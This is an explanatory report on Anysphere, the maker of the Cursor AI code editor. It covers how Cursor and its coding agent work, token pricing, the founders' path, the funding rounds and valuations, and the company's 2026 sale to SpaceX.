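# Anysphere, the Maker of Cursor: From Founding in 2022 to Its $60 Billion Sale to SpaceX

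## What is Cursor, and what did SpaceX buy?

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of artificial intelligence. Its maker, Anysphere, is a San Francisco company that four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded in 2022. On 16 June 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, and the sale closed on 14 August. SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build on 30 November 2026.

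More than a million people a day were using Cursor by May 2026, according to a CNBC figure cited in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). The "vibe coding" in that title is slang for making software by telling an AI system what you want, with little attention to the code itself. Some people use Cursor that way, but professional programmers also use it, and they read and correct what the AI produces.

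### A code editor with a borrowed core

Programmers write software as text, in languages such as Python or JavaScript, and save it in files. A sizeable project has hundreds of these files, which together make up its codebase. Programmers type the code in a code editor, which resembles a word processor but has features designed for code, such as colouring words by their function, indenting lines, matching brackets and completing half-typed names. Many editors can also run the code and help find faults in it.

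One of the most popular code editors is Visual Studio Code, or VS Code, which Microsoft gives away. Microsoft also publishes the underlying source code under a licence that lets anyone copy it, change it and sell the result. Programmers call a modified copy a fork. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) described VS Code as a "fork magnet" and counted Cursor among the forks.

Cursor's *Changelog* (2023) lists a version dated 30 March 2023, when the program still relied on Codemirror, a ready-made text-editing component for web pages. On 6 April, Anysphere moved it to a fork of VSCodium, a volunteer-made build of Microsoft's published VS Code source code. Anysphere said that VS Code already handled text editing well, so the company could spend its time on the AI features.

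The move also made it easy to win over VS Code's users. They can bring their settings and keyboard shortcuts, as Real Python explains, and most add-ons written for VS Code work in Cursor too. Programmers have little to relearn when they switch to Cursor or back to VS Code.

### One task, three ways of doing it

Suppose a programmer wants to add a login form to a website's homepage. Cursor offers three ways to do this, which differ in how much of the work the programmer leaves to Cursor.

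With completion, the programmer still writes the form. She opens the homepage file and types the email field. Cursor sends the code around her cursor, her recent edits and any automatic error warnings to an AI model, which predicts what she will type next. The prediction, probably the password field, appears in grey. According to Cursor's *Tab completion*, she presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Pressing Tab again takes her to where the model predicts her next edit, perhaps a missing line at the top of the file. If a change in this file calls for a change in another, Cursor offers to jump there.

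All this has to happen in the pause between keystrokes. According to course notes from the University of Delaware, completion tools therefore use small, fast models, which are good at continuing a pattern but poor at analysis. Completion can supply a second field that looks like the first, but it is the wrong tool for working out whether the site stores passwords safely.

For that she can use chat. She types a question in a panel beside the code, such as where the site checks passwords or what would break if she moved the form to another page. A larger model receives her question along with the relevant files and answers in prose, with code snippets where they help. Cursor calls this Ask mode. The model can read the codebase but cannot change it, so she makes any edits herself.

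The third way is the coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps. She types a single request, presses Return and watches it work. *Agent mode*, a Cursor help page, gives this same task as its example: "Add a login form to the homepage with email and password fields."

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. The software around it, which programmers call the harness, does that. The harness sends the model the request, some of the code and a list of available actions. The model returns an action, such as searching for the homepage file. The harness carries it out and sends back the result, and the model returns the next action, such as reading a file, replacing lines or running the tests. If a test fails, the harness sends back the error message, and the model generates a fix. The loop runs until the model signals that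 the task is complete or the programmer presses Stop.

The agent's edits appear as it makes them, with old and new lines marked, and the programmer can reject any edit or roll every file back to an earlier point. For a bigger job, she can ask for a plan and approve it before the agent changes anything. She can also run agents on cloud servers while she does other work. SiliconANGLE reported that after an upgrade in early 2026, Cursor could split a complex task into pieces and assign each to a separate agent.

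The harness is a large part of what Anysphere contributed. When the program became Grok Build, Bonifacic (2026) noted in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept "the agent harness that made it popular". For most of Cursor's history, though, the models the harness used belonged largely to other companies.

### Paying by the token

Those other companies are model providers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Their models run in data centres, and a program like Cursor reaches them through an API, a connection that lets one piece of software send requests to another. Providers charge by the token.

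A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. For example, a model might receive "understanding" as "under", "stand" and "ing", according to Cursor's beginner lesson *Tokens & Pricing*. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Providers count input tokens, which are everything sent to the model, separately from the output tokens it generates. Many models also work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI bills that text as output.

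Output costs more because generating text takes more computation than reading it. According to the beginners' lesson, output costs two to four times as much as input, but that range is now out of date for some leading models. In November 2026 Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, five times as much. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for its GPT-6 Sol.

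This estimate for the login form uses real Opus prices and invented token counts. A chat question that sends 5,000 tokens of code and gets 500 tokens back costs 2 cents for input and 1 cent for output. An agent calls the model many times, resending the conversation so far each time. Ten rounds at 20,000 input tokens each make 200,000 tokens, or 80 cents. The agent's 10,000 tokens of output add 20 cents, bringing the bill to a dollar, more than thirty times the cost of the question. Providers give a steep discount on input they have stored from an earlier round. If three quarters of the agent's input were discounted this way, the bill would fall to about 50 cents. That is still far more than the chat question costs, and 200,000 tokens is not an extravagant amount. Cursor equated it to about 15,000 lines of code in its 2025 documentation.

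Few of Cursor's users dealt with these sums directly, because Anysphere resold the access inside a subscription. Under the plans in force in February 2026, which Cursor's *Pricing* describes, the Pro plan at $20 a month came with unlimited completions and at least $20 worth of model use, counted at the providers' own API prices. Customers who ran through the allowance could move to a dearer plan or keep going at the same rates. Anysphere's usage data show how quickly that could happen:

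| Type of user | Typical model use per month |
| --- | --- |
| Uses completion daily | Always within $20 |
| Uses the agent a little | Often within $20 |
| Uses the agent daily | $60 to $100 |
| Runs several agents or automated tasks | Often $200 or more |

The customer paid Anysphere, and Anysphere paid the model provider. A Pro subscriber who spent the whole allowance on another company's model paid $20 for $20 of access at list price. Anysphere could make money on that customer only if it paid the provider less than list price, and it also had to supply completions.

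By November 2026, plans for new customers included only Anysphere's own models and the Grok models it trains jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. Customers on the $30 plan and above could still use Claude, GPT and Gemini by paying list price from prepaid credit. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans.

### Annualized revenue and post-money valuation

Reports on Anysphere's growth lean on two figures that are easy to misread.

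Annualized revenue, which the press also calls ARR or run rate, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. If a company earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December, its annualized revenue in December is 12 times $12 million, or $144 million, but its actual revenue for the year is $78 million. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes, and Anysphere grew very fast. Annualized revenue also leaves out costs, so a company that pays most of its income to suppliers can report a high figure and still lose money.

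Post-money valuation is the value that a funding round puts on a company, including the money just raised. If investors pay $20 million for new shares that make up 10% of the company, its post-money valuation is $200 million. Subtracting the $20 million raised gives the value before the round, $180 million. The investors have paid for only a tenth of the company, and the $200 million figure comes from applying their price to all of it. In a takeover, by contrast, the buyer has to pay for the whole company.

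### SpaceX in June 2026

Musk founded SpaceX, the buyer, in 2002 to launch spacecraft, and it later built Starlink, a satellite network through which it sells internet access. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes two later acquisitions. In March 2025 Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, acquired the social network X, formerly Twitter. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, including X. Together, these businesses had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, with $11.4 billion from Starlink, $4.1 billion from the space business and $3.2 billion from the AI business, which includes X. They lost $4.9 billion that year. SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, after a sale at $135 each that valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Musk kept control of the company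 and was expected, according to the prospectus, to hold about 82.4% of the votes, mostly through a class of shares that carry ten votes each.

Four days after the listing, SpaceX signed the agreement to buy Anysphere. SpaceX already had its own coding assistant, Grok Build, which did much the same job as Cursor and whose name Cursor later took. The purchase gave SpaceX Cursor's editor and harness, the people who had built them, the subscribers, and Composer, a line of coding models that Anysphere had begun to release in October 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all competitors of SpaceX's AI unit, still owned the other models that Cursor's users could choose, and any rival could still copy the VS Code base.

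### Timeline

- **2022:** Four MIT students found Anysphere.
- **6 April 2023:** Anysphere moves Cursor, already in use, onto a fork of VS Code's published code.
- **October 2023:** Anysphere announces $8 million of funding in a round led by OpenAI's startup fund.
- **January 2025:** Anysphere's annualized revenue passes $100 million.
- **29 October 2025:** Anysphere releases the first Composer model.
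- **November 2025:** Investors put in $2.3 billion at a post-money valuation of $29.3 billion.
- **21 April 2026:** SpaceX announces that it is working with Anysphere on AI models and has obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion.
- **16 June 2026:** The two companies sign a binding contract of sale.
- **14 August 2026:** The sale closes, and Anysphere becomes a subsidiary of SpaceX.
- **30 November 2026:** SpaceX renames Cursor as Grok Build.

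## Who founded Anysphere, and how did they come to build Cursor?

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark started Anysphere in early 2022, when they were all in their early twenties. Truell became chief executive, Sanger chief operating officer, Asif chief product officer and Lunnemark chief technology officer. They spent most of that year on other projects, including a design tool for mechanical engineers and an encrypted messenger, and began Cursor, a code editor, only towards the end of it.

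### Four programmers from MIT

Truell grew up in New York City and attended Horace Mann, a private school in the Bronx, where he met Sanger. *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Truell started coding at 11 to make his own mobile games. He also helped build a robotic dog that learned from feedback, according to Summify's *Michael Truell*, a machine-made summary of a talk he gave at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In 2016 he co-created Halite, a competition in which contestants write programs that play a game against each other. It drew more than 10,000 people over three seasons.

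At 18, after his first year at MIT, Truell spent a summer at Google working on language models for ranking items in a feed. There he met Ali Partovi, an early investor in Facebook and Airbnb, who was recruiting for Neo Scholars, a programme that takes on 30 young technologists a year. Truell finished Partovi's written coding test so quickly that Partovi decided to invest in whatever he did next, and Partovi later became one of Anysphere's first investors. Truell also had an early job writing internal software for a biotechnology company. He recalled in *Michael Truell*, a 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, that the company needed far more tools than he had time to build.

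Sanger started coding at 14, according to Peak XV's *Cursor Co-Founder Aman Sanger on the Journey from 0-$100M in 12 Months*. Asif and Lunnemark both competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, and Lunnemark, who is Swedish, won a medal, according to NeuronFeed's *Arvid Lunnemark*. Contrary Research says all four founders met at MIT, where they studied computer science and mathematics. However, Truell and Sanger already knew each other from school.

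Accounts differ on whether Truell finished his degree. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he dropped out. According to Summify, the founders tried their startup ideas after graduating, and MIT News lists Truell in the class of 2021 and the other three in the class of 2022. A class year doesn't prove that someone graduated, but the dropout account seems less well supported. If Truell graduated in 2021, only the other three were still students when the company began.

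### Copilot and the scaling papers

The founders' interest in AI products began in 2020, when OpenAI published its first papers on scaling laws. The papers showed that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. In an October 2024 interview with all four founders (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Cursor Team*), Truell said the attraction was that the models would get much better even if nobody had another new idea.

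When Truell asked Sanger why scaling alone wouldn't be enough, Sanger went through anger and denial, by his own account, before accepting that it would be. He then became the group's most committed believer and wore a T-shirt with the scaling formulas on it. In June 2022 he bet Asif's roommate, Shengtong Zhang, that an AI system would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2024. Asif thought he was delusional, but Google DeepMind's system came within one point of gold that summer.

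Unlike the scaling papers, which were theory, GitHub Copilot was something the founders could use. The completion tool, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, came out in a test version in 2021 and suggested the next one to three lines as a programmer typed. All four founders worked in Vim, an old keyboard-driven editor with a devoted following. Copilot ran only in VS Code, so Sanger switched editors to use it. Lunnemark liked that he could replace a wrong suggestion just by typing another character. Truell told Lenny's Podcast that Copilot was the first AI product he and his co-founders had found useful.

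The founders decided against building something better for programmers, an obvious next step, because they thought large companies and well-funded laboratories had the field covered. In a June 2026 speech, Truell recalled thinking, "There's no room, there's not much to do" (Lake, 2026, *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*).

### A design tool and a secret messenger

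So they considered how other kinds of office work would change as AI improved, and chose mechanical engineering because it looked "sleepy" and uncompetitive. They wanted to build something like Copilot for engineers, who design parts as three-dimensional models in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Founderboat's *We are in a market that's had an iPod moment* (2025) describes a broader plan to build "a cursor for X" in many fields, starting with CAD. Truell later called it "a bad idea".

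He gave several reasons on Lenny's Podcast. None of the founders was a mechanical engineer, and they knew the work only through friends. The AI models of early 2022 were little use for it, so Anysphere would have had to train its own. That required examples of three-dimensional parts and the steps engineers had taken to build them. Little of this data was online, and it was hard to get from the companies that had it. But public code was abundant, and Copilot already showed what a model trained on it could do. The founders also found that they didn't much care about mechanical engineering.

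Truell told the podcast that this phase lasted four months, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on the Y Combinator talk, writes that the switch to coding came after about six months.

Most accounts of Anysphere's founding omit its messaging service or give it only a line, although the service was also called Anysphere. Zhang, Lunnemark and Asif (2022) described it in a cryptography paper, *Formal Security Definition of Metadata-Private Messaging*, published on 5 September 2022, and listed their employer as Anysphere, Inc., of New York.

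Ordinary encrypted messengers hide what people write, but whoever runs the servers can still see who is writing to whom, and when. Anysphere was meant to hide that as well. A user's device sent the server an encrypted request for a message. The server ran a calculation on the request without decrypting it and returned the right message without identifying it. On its code page, Anysphere promised that this would hold even if an attacker controlled every server.

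In the paper, Zhang and his co-authors described a flaw they had found in existing versions of two earlier systems, one of them the basis for their own. An attacker who controlled the server and one of a user's contacts might be able to work out who else that user was talking to. They also conceded that Anysphere did not meet the strictest definition of privacy they had written, and that the working version leaked a little information in exchange for efficiency. They had put the service into use, but it never became popular. According to its code page, it will get no new features.

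In the 2024 interview Truell gave a different account of the projects before Cursor, describing tools for financial professionals who write code in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and experiments in using language models to check programs for bugs. Lenny Rachitsky, who conducted the podcast interview, summed up the period in Lenny's Newsletter's *The rise of Cursor* as a pivot "from automating CAD to automating code". The change was less direct than that. Four to six months of CAD work would have ended around the middle of 2022, Lunnemark and Asif were publishing on messaging in September, and Cursor did not exist until the end of the year. The smaller programming tools probably came somewhere in between.

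### Back to code

By then the founders had used Copilot for more than a year and had seen little change in it. Asif remembered being frustrated: "the ceiling is getting higher, why are they not making new things?" Truell, speaking as a competitor, later said this was because most of the people behind the first Copilot had moved on and Microsoft had trouble coordinating the departments involved. He also thought Microsoft's size protected it less in this market than in most, since programmers could easily try several tools and keep the best.

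In late 2022, the founders got early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. Truell said that the improvement "felt enormous". It made the predictions of the scaling papers concrete and let the founders build much more straight away. They concluded that all programming would eventually be done through such models and that programmers would need a different kind of tool.

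Truell has told the story differently elsewhere. On Lenny's Podcast he emphasized the founders' boredom with mechanical engineering and the lack of ambition they saw in existing coding tools. At Y Combinator he added that they were desperate after their first ideas had failed. These reasons can all be true, but only GPT-4 explains the timing, since Copilot had seemed stale for a while and the CAD project had been over for months.

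### Why build a whole editor?

The quickest way to give programmers access to GPT-4 would have been an add-on for VS Code, like Copilot. Users could have installed it in a minute without changing anything else.

The founders objected that an add-on can change an editor only through the hooks that the editor's maker provides. Those hooks were enough to show a line or two of suggested text at the cursor, but the founders expected programming to change a great deal within a few years, and the editor's interface to change with it. Truell called the room that existing editors left for such changes "so, so, so limited".

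The founders designed Cursor's completion to jump to the programmer's next edit, where Copilot only continued the current line. Asif gave the example of an edit that obviously calls for another one 18 lines further down. A Vim user can type a command to get there, but he thought the model should predict the jump. Cursor also had to show which lines would be removed and what would replace them, without breaking the programmer's concentration. By October 2024 Anysphere was planning four or five ways of displaying proposed changes, because a quick suggestion and a large block of new code call for different layouts. Lunnemark also wanted Cursor to suggest commands to run, or take the programmer to a definition she needed to check and then bring her back.

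Owning the editor also let Anysphere design the interface and train the models behind it together. Asif said the people doing the two jobs sat about 18 feet apart, and Sanger added that they were often the same person.

Some rival startups had skipped the editor and were trying to build an AI system that would do all the programming. Truell thought the models of the time made too many mistakes for that, and he and his co-founders wanted the programmer to stay in control. They used Cursor all day for their own work, which kept them realistic about what it could do.

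Building their own editor took a lot of work, however. Because the first version did not use VS Code, the founders had to provide codebase navigation, error tracking, a built-in command line, connections to remote servers and support for many programming languages. Programmers take these features for granted, and none of them has anything to do with AI. Truell has said that they built this version "from scratch", though it relied on CodeMirror for text editing.

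Truell has given different figures for how long Cursor took to build, depending on the milestone. In his 2026 speech he described about two weeks of work on a prototype at the end of 2022, "in a cave" and "in our underwear". On the podcast he said that it took perhaps five weeks before the founders could give up their old editors, and about three months from the first line of code to the public launch, which would put the launch around March 2023. Anysphere then switched to VS Code's published code on 6 April, largely because of feedback from its first users.

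Truell compared the new arrangement to the many web browsers built on Chromium, Google's published browser code. But Anysphere has to keep merging Microsoft's updates into its own copy, and every new customer has to change editors, although Sanger had switched editors to use Copilot. Few companies had ever made money from code editors, and sceptics expected that to continue. Truell argued that editors had earned little because they could do only so much for a programmer, and that AI would remove that limit.

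### A cold start and a small team

The first two people to try Cursor didn't like it. Some testers "ran away from us kicking and screaming", Truell said in the speech Lake reported, but a few developers used it every day. On the podcast, he remembered "an immediate rush of interest" from the public, when the founders had expected to build for a couple of hundred people for a long time. The accounts may differ because the bad reception came from private tests before the launch. Truell admitted that the launch version "wasn't very good" and said growth felt slow at first, because a steady monthly percentage increase on a small base is still small.

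Anysphere put little effort into sales or marketing in this period. According to Summify, Cursor spread mostly by word of mouth among developers, helped a little by one co-founder's social media posts about AI. Users reported bugs and swapped tips on Discord, a group-chat service, and Anysphere hired many of its staff from among them.

Anysphere hired slowly, even after OpenAI's startup fund backed it in 2023, and Truell later thought it had been too slow. He said the founders spent too long looking for people like themselves, very young and from famous universities, when some of their best early recruits were further into their careers. Candidates came to the office for two days and built a small project, usually in Anysphere's own codebase. The founders expected to drop this test after the first few hires, but Anysphere was still using it in 2025.

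When Truell gave the podcast interview in the first half of 2025, Anysphere had "going on 60" people, most of them in engineering, research and design. An employee who joined that July puts the figure at about 70 on a personal website, leerob. Another count puts it at roughly 150 in August. Anysphere is unlikely to have doubled in a month, so probably either one figure is wrong or the two cover different groups of staff. By April 2026 it had more than 300 employees.

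Lunnemark left in October 2025 to found Integrous Research, an AI safety laboratory. The other three founders stayed, and Truell was still chief executive when SpaceX agreed to buy the company.

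## Who funded Anysphere, and at what valuations?

Anysphere had raised about $3.4 billion by November 2025, nearly all of it in the last two of its five main funding rounds. Its post-money valuation rose from $400 million in August 2024 to $29.3 billion fifteen months later. Most of the money came from venture capital firms. Two of them, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital, took part in every round from 2024 on. OpenAI's startup fund, Google and Nvidia also bought shares.

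### The rounds

Startups usually call their first sizeable funding round the seed round and label later ones with letters, starting with Series A. In each round, one or two lead investors negotiate the price, and the others invest on the same terms.

Cursor (2025) announced in a press release that it had raised $2.3 billion in its Series D at a post-money valuation of $29.3 billion. The evidence for some of the earlier valuations is second-hand. Cursor's *Series A and Magic* lists the $60 million raised and the investors but no valuation, and the $400 million valuation comes from Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter. SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere raises $900M for its AI-powered Cursor code editor* (2025) cites Bloomberg for the Series C valuation of $9.9 billion.

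Reports of the Series B valuation range from $2.4 billion, in SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024), to $2.6 billion, in Data Phoenix. The $100 million raised probably explains part of the gap. A later Data Phoenix article gives a valuation of $2.5 billion before the investment, which comes to $2.6 billion with the new money added.

The seed round is the least detailed, as McKay's *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE* reported the $8 million without a valuation. Four days before SpaceX announced its option to buy the company, Bloomberg Law's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) described the last round, which never closed.

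| Round | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Announced October 2023 | $8 million | Undisclosed | OpenAI Startup Fund | McKay |
| Series A | August 2024 | $60 million | $400 million | Andreessen Horowitz (Thrive as co-lead in some reports) | Cursor; Data Phoenix |
| Series B | Reported December 2024 | $100 million | About $2.6 billion | Thrive, Andreessen Horowitz | SiliconANGLE; Data Phoenix |
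| Series C | June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion | Thrive | SiliconANGLE |
| Series D | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | Accel, Coatue | Cursor (amount and valuation); SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) (leads) |
| Talks, never completed | April 2026 | About $2 billion | Over $52 billion | Andreessen Horowitz and others | Bloomberg Law |

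If all the money went to Anysphere for new shares, dividing the amount raised by the post-money valuation gives the share of the company that the new investors bought. That share was 15% in Series A, about 4% in Series B, 9% in Series C and about 8% in Series D ($2.3 billion / $29.3 billion). Anysphere raised 38 times as much in Series D as in Series A while giving up about half as large a share.

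### OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as owners

According to McKay, Anysphere had raised $11 million in total by the time it announced the seed round, so about $3 million had come in earlier. The seed round may have closed months before the announcement. Benzinga's *OpenAI-Backed Startup Anysphere Raises $400M In New Funding Round* dates it to July 2023 and adds the venture firms Sequoia Capital and BoxGroup to the investors. (The headline is wrong, since $400 million was the valuation under discussion for the next round.) Another investor was Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub when it released Copilot, the tool Cursor set out to beat.

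OpenAI probably invested because Cursor's AI features ran on its models at the time, so if Cursor succeeded, OpenAI would gain a large customer as well as a profit on its shares. It invested again in the Series A, alongside Noam Brown, one of its researchers, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In 2025 OpenAI considered buying Anysphere before turning to a rival, Windsurf.

Google and Nvidia first invested in the Series D, when Anysphere was planning to spend heavily on training its own models. Nvidia sells chips for training, and Google rents out computing capacity and sells access to its Gemini models. Anysphere meant to use some of the money to deepen its partnerships with the two companies, according to Outlook Business' *AI Coding Start-up Anysphere Raises $2.3 Billion*, so some of their investment would have come back to them as orders. Nvidia was also a customer of Anysphere,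 as was OpenAI, according to Accel's *Our Series D in Cursor* (2025).

Google and OpenAI may also have invested defensively. Both had their own coding tools, and a stake in Anysphere would pay off if programmers preferred Cursor. But owning shares did not commit either company to keep supplying models on good terms. Anthropic, another important supplier, does not appear in any published list of investors.

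### Why investors bid unasked in late 2024

In November 2024, three months after Anysphere's Series A, it became public that venture firms were making the company unsolicited investment offers. The bidders included Benchmark, Index Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive, and their offers valued Anysphere at up to $2.5 billion, more than six times its August valuation.

Data Phoenix attributes the bidding to Anysphere's growth. Its annualized revenue rose twelvefold in six months, from $4 million in April to about $48 million, or $4 million a month, in October. An offer of $2.5 billion was about 52 times annualized revenue, which is very expensive if a company stops growing but can look cheap by the following summer for one growing that fast.

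Investors who waited for a formal round risked facing a much higher price or finding no shares on offer, because Anysphere had just raised $60 million and had no pressing need for more. Venture firms also make most of their profit from a handful of companies, and missing one of those costs them more than overpaying for several others. Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, which already owned shares, led the round. Six months later, Series C investors valued the company at nearly four times as much.

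In *Investing in Cursor*, Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) explained why Andreessen Horowitz thought Anysphere would stay ahead. They expected programmers to keep working alongside AI models, which would make the program connecting the two very valuable, and they said Cursor's users "rarely switch back" to other editors.

Accel, a venture firm that joined in Series C, expected Cursor's lead to reinforce itself because developers who use Cursor produce detailed data on how they work, which Anysphere uses to improve the product and attract more developers. Accel added in *Our Investment in Cursor* (2025) that a market leader gets more than its share of talent, capital and computing capacity.

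Both firms were writing to celebrate their own investments, and their theory had an obvious weakness. Cursor had won many of its users because switching from VS Code was so easy, and switching to the next good tool might be just as easy. Truell had made the same point about Microsoft's Copilot.

### What the money bought

Bornstein and his colleagues praised the founders for knowing what they did not need to do, such as train a new foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind OpenAI sells. But later funding was meant partly for Anysphere's own models. Verdict reported that most of the $900 million from Series C would go on research and development, particularly of the company's AI models. In the Series D release, Cursor listed technical research, product development and "frontier model training" as uses for the money, and gave Composer as an example.

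The rest of the plan was mostly hiring. According to Verdict, the staff grew from 60 in April 2025 to more than 100 by early June, so the employee's figure of about 70 for July seems too low. By November Anysphere had over 250 people and a second office, in New York.

Anysphere also bought other companies, including Supermaven, a code-completion startup founded by Jacob Jackson, in November 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Supermaven's staff joined the Cursor team, and Anysphere shut down the separate Supermaven product about a year later.

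In July 2025, Anysphere bought Koala, which made software for tracking sales and customers. Anysphere wanted some of Koala's engineers but had no use for its product, and Koala later closed. The engineers formed a team to get Cursor ready for large companies, which tend to ask for features that individual programmers can do without, such as central control over accounts and records of who used what.

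Graphite was a bigger and different kind of purchase. The New York startup made tools for code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before adding them to a shared codebase. In December 2025, Anysphere agreed to buy it for a mix of cash and shares, reportedly at well over Graphite's last valuation of $290 million. Anysphere kept the product.

Coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so code review was a sensible place for Anysphere to expand. It already sold an automated reviewer called Bugbot, which Accel said more than 3,000 customers had adopted within weeks of its launch. Accel had predicted in November that Anysphere would move into the other tools programmers use after writing code.

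If Anysphere valued the shares it gave Graphite's owners at the Series D price, those shares roughly doubled in value by the time SpaceX completed its purchase eight months later.

### The round that SpaceX interrupted

By 17 April 2026, Anysphere was in advanced talks to raise about $2 billion more. Bloomberg Law reported a valuation of over $50 billion before the new money, which would have given investors in the round a little under 4% of the company. It said Andreessen Horowitz was set to co-lead the round, Nvidia planned to invest and Thrive was in talks to take part. Sacra, which researches private companies, also named Battery Ventures as a possible investor.

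On 21 April SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy all of Anysphere for $60 billion. Relying on a TechCrunch report, Malik (2026) wrote in *SpaceX Disrupts $2B Fundraise With Surprise $60B Buyout Offer* that the funding round had been days from closing and that the offer effectively halted it. Later reports are consistent with this account. Sacra found no announcement of the round before the two companies signed their agreement, and in June Newcomer's *Cursor Investors Set for Epic Payout from Musk's Juggernaut* noted that the existing backers would collect a payout "instead of having to re-up their bets".

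Nobody bought shares at a $50 billion valuation, and according to Newcomer, a newsletter on venture capital, "not everyone was convinced" by the price. SpaceX's offer is still usually compared with it. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, described the $60 billion as the price under negotiation plus a $10 billion premium. That comparison correctly uses the valuation before new money, because the $2 billion was never invested.

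### What the shares were worth at $60 billion

A $1 million investment in the Series A, at a $400 million valuation, would have bought 0.25% of Anysphere. At the $60 billion sale price, 0.25% of the company is worth $150 million.

The investor would have received less because of dilution. Later rounds add new shares, so the old shares become a smaller part of the whole. Series B investors bought 3.8% of the company, which left everyone else with 96.2% of their former percentage. Series C left them with 90.9% of that, and Series D with 92.2% of what remained, or about 81% overall. The investor's 0.25% would have shrunk to about 0.20%, worth about $121 million.

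Anysphere also gave shares to employees and to Graphite's owners. If we assume these grants diluted the investor by another 10%, the stake would have been worth $109 million.

The same calculation works for each round as a whole. This table leaves out the employee grants and assumes that Anysphere issued new shares for all the money.

| Round | Share sold | Share left after later rounds | Value at $60 billion | Multiple of money invested |
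| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 15.0% | 12.1% | $7.2 billion | 121 |
| Series B | 3.8% | 3.2% | $1.9 billion | 19 |
| Series C | 9.1% | 8.4% | $5.0 billion | 5.6 |
| Series D | 7.8% | 7.8% | $4.7 billion | 2.0 |

Andreessen Horowitz was the largest outside shareholder, with about 10%, worth $6 billion at SpaceX's price, according to The Star's *Andreessen, Thrive set for SpaceX windfall* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Thrive had about 7%, worth $4.2 billion. It was also an early investor in SpaceX, so it had a stake in both companies.

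Newcomer, citing Forbes, reported a much higher estimate of $10 billion for Andreessen Horowitz's stake. That would be 17% of Anysphere, more than all the shares sold in Series A and Series B represented after dilution, and other investors had bought some of those shares. Bloomberg's figure is more plausible. It also fits Newcomer's August report, which valued the firm's stakes in Anysphere and another startup, OpenRouter, at a little over $8 billion combined. The firm had invested about $320 million in the two companies. Even if all of it had gone into Anysphere, a $6 billion stake would be worth nearly 19 times the investment.

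Quartz (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $2.7 billion for each founder, including Lunnemark, who had already left. Together, that is 18% of the sale price. Investors from Series A to Series D held roughly another 32%, which leaves about half the company for employees, the earliest backers and everyone else. That seems like a lot, so the Forbes estimate may be too low, or the founders may have sold some shares.

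SpaceX paid all of them in its own stock. When the sale closed in August, Newcomer wrote that it was unclear whether or when the investors could sell their shares.

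## How fast did revenue grow, and what do the figures measure?

Anysphere's annualized revenue rose about fortyfold in seventeen months, from $100 million in January 2025 to about $4 billion in June 2026, when the company agreed to the sale. Over the last twelve of those months, Anysphere probably took in only about $1.7 billion, because revenue in most of them was much lower than in the last.

### Where the figures come from

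As a private company, Anysphere did not have to publish accounts. It released revenue figures when it announced funding rounds in June and November 2025. The other figures come from reporters and from research firms such as Sacra. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by Sacra analyst Asplund, gives estimates going back to November 2024. The main reports for 2026 are from Bloomberg, Fortune (2026), the investment news site Oninvest, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which published 鲍's profile *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*.

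| Date | Annualized revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | $4 million | Press report | Data Phoenix |
| October 2024 | $48 million | Press report | Data Phoenix |
| November 2024 | $65 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| January 2025 | $100 million | Press reports | Various (Asplund has February) |
| April 2025 | $200 million | Outside estimate | Asplund |
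| June 2025 | Over $500 million | Company statement | Series C announcement |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Company statement | Series D announcement |
| December 2025 | $1.2 billion | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| February 2026 | About $2 billion | Press report | 鲍 |
| May 2026 | $3 billion | Press report | Bloomberg |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | Press reports and outside estimate | Fortune; Oninvest; Asplund |

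The February figure is inferred from 鲍, who writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion by then, about $500 million more than Cursor. Asplund dates the $4 billion to 2025 but must mean 2026, since the same sentence gives $1.2 billion for the end of 2025.

### $4 billion or $2.6 billion?

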